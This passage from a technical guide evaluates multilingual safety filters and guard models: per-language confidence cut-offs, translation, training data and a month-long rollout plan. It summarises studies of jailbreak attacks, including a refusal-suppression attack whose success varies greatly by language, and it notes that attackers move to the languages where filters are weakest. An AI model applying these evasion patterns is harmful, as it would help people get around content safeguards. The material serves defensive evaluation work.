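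Meta's researchers reduced refusals in every language by training Llama specifically for translation. In a hand-checked sample, the new version translated every message that the old one had flagged as refused. But it improved toxicity detection in only 11 of the 17 languages, and most of those 11 were high-resource.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. Three commercial models chose the user's intent from a list and gave each option a probability. The system acted automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person.

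Among requests that a model understood correctly in both languages, the English version passed the cut-off more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Translating the non-English versions into English beforehand reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, translation raised the share of Swahili requests handled automatically from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English, but the error rate among the automatically handled requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

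Most of these requests had been translated from English, which makes them unusually easy to translate back. But requests that native speakers wrote in five African languages also passed the cut-off more often after machine translation, by 13 to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that translation raises a model's confidence, but the model was choosing between requests such as "set an alarm" and "play music", which are easier to translate than a veiled threat. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list both translation and separate cut-offs as untested for agent guards.

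### A threshold example with invented scores

As with perplexity, a team can set a safety filter's cut-off from harmless messages alone. For detectors of machine-written text, *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes setting either a separate cut-off for each language or a shared one based on harmless messages from all languages.

The following scores are invented. The filter flags any message that scores above the cut-off.

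| Language | Ten harmless messages | Ten harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 45 | 40, 55, 60, 65, 68, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 |
| Amharic | 30, 35, 40, 45, 52, 55, 58, 60, 65, 75 | 62, 72, 78, 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 94, 96 |

The classifier ranks messages well in both languages, but it gives harmless Amharic higher scores than harmless English.

| Cut-off | English false alarms | English misses | Amharic false alarms | Amharic misses |
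|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for both | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 70 for both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 for English, 70 for Amharic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with a shared cut-off of 50, separate cut-offs flag five fewer harmless Amharic messages but let one more harmful message through. That is probably a good trade, although it helps attackers as well as users.

Suppose a worse classifier gives ten harmless Amharic messages the scores 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and gives ten harmful ones the same scores. A cut-off of 20 flags eight harmless messages and misses two harmful ones. A cut-off of 80 flags two harmless messages and misses eight harmful ones. False alarms and misses add up to ten at any cut-off, so raising the cut-off to avoid one more false alarm means missing one more harmful message.

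In the hate-speech test on romanised Hindi, PolyGuard looked too strict and the larger Qwen3Guard too lenient, but both ranked sentences little better than chance. Each model's false-alarm and miss rates added up to about 97%, close to the 100% expected from guessing. Changing the cut-off would make one model behave more like the other without making either useful.

### How well separate cut-offs work

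Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models that assign probabilities to fixed options. Some of the tasks involved content safety, but most did not. For each model, the researchers set a cut-off at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. With the same cut-off, average accuracy was 92.6% in 13 other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, where the error rate was twice that in English.

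Setting a separate cut-off for each language fixed most of this with little data. On new items, average accuracy was 93.7% with 50 labels per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But the models could then answer fewer questions automatically: 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Changing the cut-off also can't fix the models' less reliable ranking of their answers in Tamil, where the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.853.

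Safety tasks may need more than a new cut-off. On a human-translated toxicity test, average accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili and 20 points lower in Thai than in English.

A cut-off that just meets its target on the sample often misses it on new messages. When Yao and colleagues fitted separate cut-offs to a 5% error rate, the rate on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time. A stricter method accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. With 300 labels per language, this method found an acceptable cut-off in 63% of trials for one model and 55% for another. For gpt-6-luna, it succeeded in only 18% of trials, even with 500 labels.

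Applying the English guarantee to other languages is unsafe. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that the guarantee holds only if accuracy drops by no more than about one percentage point, and concluded that each language needs its own calibration sample.

### Training data and small guards

If a classifier ranks messages badly, it needs better training or a replacement. Du and colleagues trained models in 81 controlled runs and found that a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses of accuracy. Additional examples helped less after about 2,000, and no amount of data fully closed the gap with English.

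The choice of underlying model can matter more. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 were 13.6 to 17.8 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 were 2.9 to 5.7 points less accurate. A team that gets poor results in one language should therefore try a guard built on a different model before paying for new data.

Adding languages to a guard's training data can also weaken its protection in the original language. In an early version of HaloGuard's data, harmless translations made up nearly two-thirds of the examples, and the guard caught less harm in English. Astroware AI then limited how many translations each topic could contribute, but balancing the data did not fix the final guard's false alarms in its two weakest language groups.

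Guards may not need separate training for each language. *IndicGuard* (2026) compares guards trained on one language with guards trained on 11, and finds that their F1 scores for Urdu prompts differ by less than two points. *CREST* (2025) trains on 13 high-resource languages to cover 100, which would greatly reduce labelling if the guard's skill transfers between languages.

None of these studies isolates the benefit of examples that native speakers wrote from scratch. Even the *AfriGuard* prompts began in English. Indirect evidence suggests that the difference matters. Du and colleagues tested models on the same items in two translations, one by a person and one by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the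 language model's. A guard trained and tested on machine translations will probably look better than it is.

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small, 237-million-parameter guard for Bangla on all three written forms of each prompt. It missed 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% in mixed text and 0.4% in romanised text, while the existing guards they tested missed 30% to 63%. The training and test prompts came from the same six sources, which gives the new guard an advantage.

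Its false alarm rate is still almost unknown, because 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts are the templated product complaints mentioned earlier. A filter that blocked everything except such complaints would miss no harmful prompts and flag only 17.5% of the harmless ones, but would be useless in a real service. BanglaVeilGuard blocked about four in ten harmless prompts when its developers tested it on a more varied set.

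*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive method that needs no training in the other languages. The method compares the meaning of each prompt with a stored list of English attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1% or less, it caught 78% to 92% of attacks that followed well-known templates, but it was unreliable on more varied harmful requests. It can therefore serve as an additional layer but cannot replace a guard.

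### Whether defences tested in English work elsewhere

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two attacks and two defences in ten languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They used six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

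One attack turned requests into formal logic, and the other added instructions meant to prevent a refusal. The second attack's success varied widely by language. On one set of 200 harmful requests, it never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in English but succeeded 47.5% of the time in Swahili and 45% in Chinese. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 15% of the time in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. Anyone testing only in English would have badly misjudged both models.

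The first defence was a prompt that told the model to check its own answer for harm. The next table shows the percentage of unsafe replies without and then with the defence. "Attack" means the attack with added instructions.

| Model and test | English | German | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, attack | 0 → 0 | 30.5 → 0 | 13.0 → 0 | 47.5 → 0 |
| GPT-4o, attack | 15.0 → 0.5 | 30.5 → 2.0 | 82.0 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 3.5 |
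| Llama 3.1 70B, attack | 47.5 → 84.5 | 23.5 → 32.5 | 87.5 → 84.0 | 85.5 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain requests | 6.0 → 11.5 | 13.5 → 7.0 | 54.0 → 59.5 | 45.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain requests | 11.5 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 28.0 | 44.5 → 36.0 | 17.0 → 3.0 |

The defence worked well for Claude and GPT-4o, although a quarter of the Bengali attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. It made Llama 70B less safe in English and German. With Qwen 7B, it raised the unsafe rate for plain requests in English and lowered it in Swahili. Some of the apparent gains may come from failures to answer, because the unsafe rate leaves out replies that the judging model labelled invalid.

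The second defence was a small classifier that read the chatbot's replies. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen 7B's replies to plain requests, and its best F1 on new replies of that kind was 0.89. On other models' replies to plain requests, one of the best versions still caught 89% of the bad replies, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Part of that drop may be because some of the other models gave fewer bad replies, which lowers the share of flags that are correct.

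All the requests in this study were harmful, so it can't show how many harmless requests either defence would block. A team that adopts a defence should test it with its own chatbot in every language it serves, using both harmful and harmless requests.

### Warnings, human review and appeals

A service can respond to a doubtful message by warning the sender, asking a person to review it, or blocking it but allowing an appeal. A warning delays a harmless user by a few seconds, but an attacker can ignore it, so warnings are suitable only when the possible harm is minor.

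Human review turns some false alarms into delays, and these may affect some languages more than others. With the cut-off of 0.9 in Yao and colleagues' test, gpt-6-luna would send 41% of English requests and 64% of Swahili ones to a person. Its answer was already right for half of those Swahili requests. Review also fails if the reviewers don't know the dialect, as when Kenyan moderators had to guess at Tanzanian posts.

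An appeals process doesn't help users who never appeal, as the audit of Meta found. A service can compensate by having native speakers review a random sample of blocked messages in each language, whether or not anyone appealed.

### Whether exemptions invite attackers

One objection to treating a language or script more leniently is that attackers will switch to it. The Quechua speakers who switched languages to avoid removals show that people do respond to such gaps. An attacker who can choose any language will use the one with the highest miss rate, so weak protection in one language can undermine protection in all the others.

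Whether leniency creates such a gap depends on what the filter still checks. If a script rule exempts N'Ko, a guard model that classifies text by meaning still checks it. If the guard model can't interpret N'Ko, blocking the whole script stops attackers from using it, but also blocks everyone else who writes in it. Attackers can still use fluent Zulu or Swahili, which pass every script rule.

A separate cut-off does not necessarily favour attackers. In the invented example, the filter missed one harmful message in ten in both English and Amharic, so an attacker would gain nothing by switching languages. But when the classifier ranked messages no better than chance, a cut-off that let through 80% of harmless messages also let through 80% of harmful ones. In that case a separate cut-off would favour attackers, and the team needs a better classifier or human review.

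The team can also be lenient about some harms and strict about others. HaloGuard has a separate cut-off for each category of harm, so a service could keep the cut-off for weapons strict in every language and relax the one for insults. Attackers may try to make a message look as if it belongs to a language with looser cut-offs, so the team should test mixed-language messages and send serious cases to a reviewer if the software can't identify the language.

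### One month, ten languages

A small team could work in this order:

1. **Days 1 to 3: Limit the character rules.** Apply script rules only to names and links, and use the narrow rules for invisible characters. Pass messages that the old rules would have blocked to the guard model, and keep a record of them.
2. **Days 2 to 10: Build the test sets.** For each language, collect 500 harmless messages from real use, including romanised and mixed text, and have native speakers write or check 300 harmful ones. If two speakers each spend 30 seconds labelling every message, that takes each of them just under seven hours. Writing the harmful messages will take longer.
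3. **Days 11 to 13: Measure.** Set aside 200 harmless and 200 harmful messages per language. Run the filter on the rest, and calculate both error rates and the AUC. Check that any gap between languages is larger than chance would produce.
4. **Days 14 to 20: Choose a remedy for each language.** If the AUC is good, set a separate cut-off from the 300 remaining harmless messages. A target of 5% false positives then depends on 15 messages, while a target of 1% would depend on only three. If the AUC is poor, try translation and a guard built on a different model.
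5. **Days 21 to 25: Check the result.** Run the chosen setup on the messages set aside earlier, then on disguised versions of them and on whole conversations. If a language still has an AUC near chance, turn off automatic blocking there for all but the gravest harms, and send doubtful messages to reviewers who know the language.
6. **Days 26 to 30: Launch and keep sampling.** Open an appeals channel in all ten languages. Each week, have native speakers check a random sample of blocked and passed messages. Commission new training data first for the languages in which no remedy worked.
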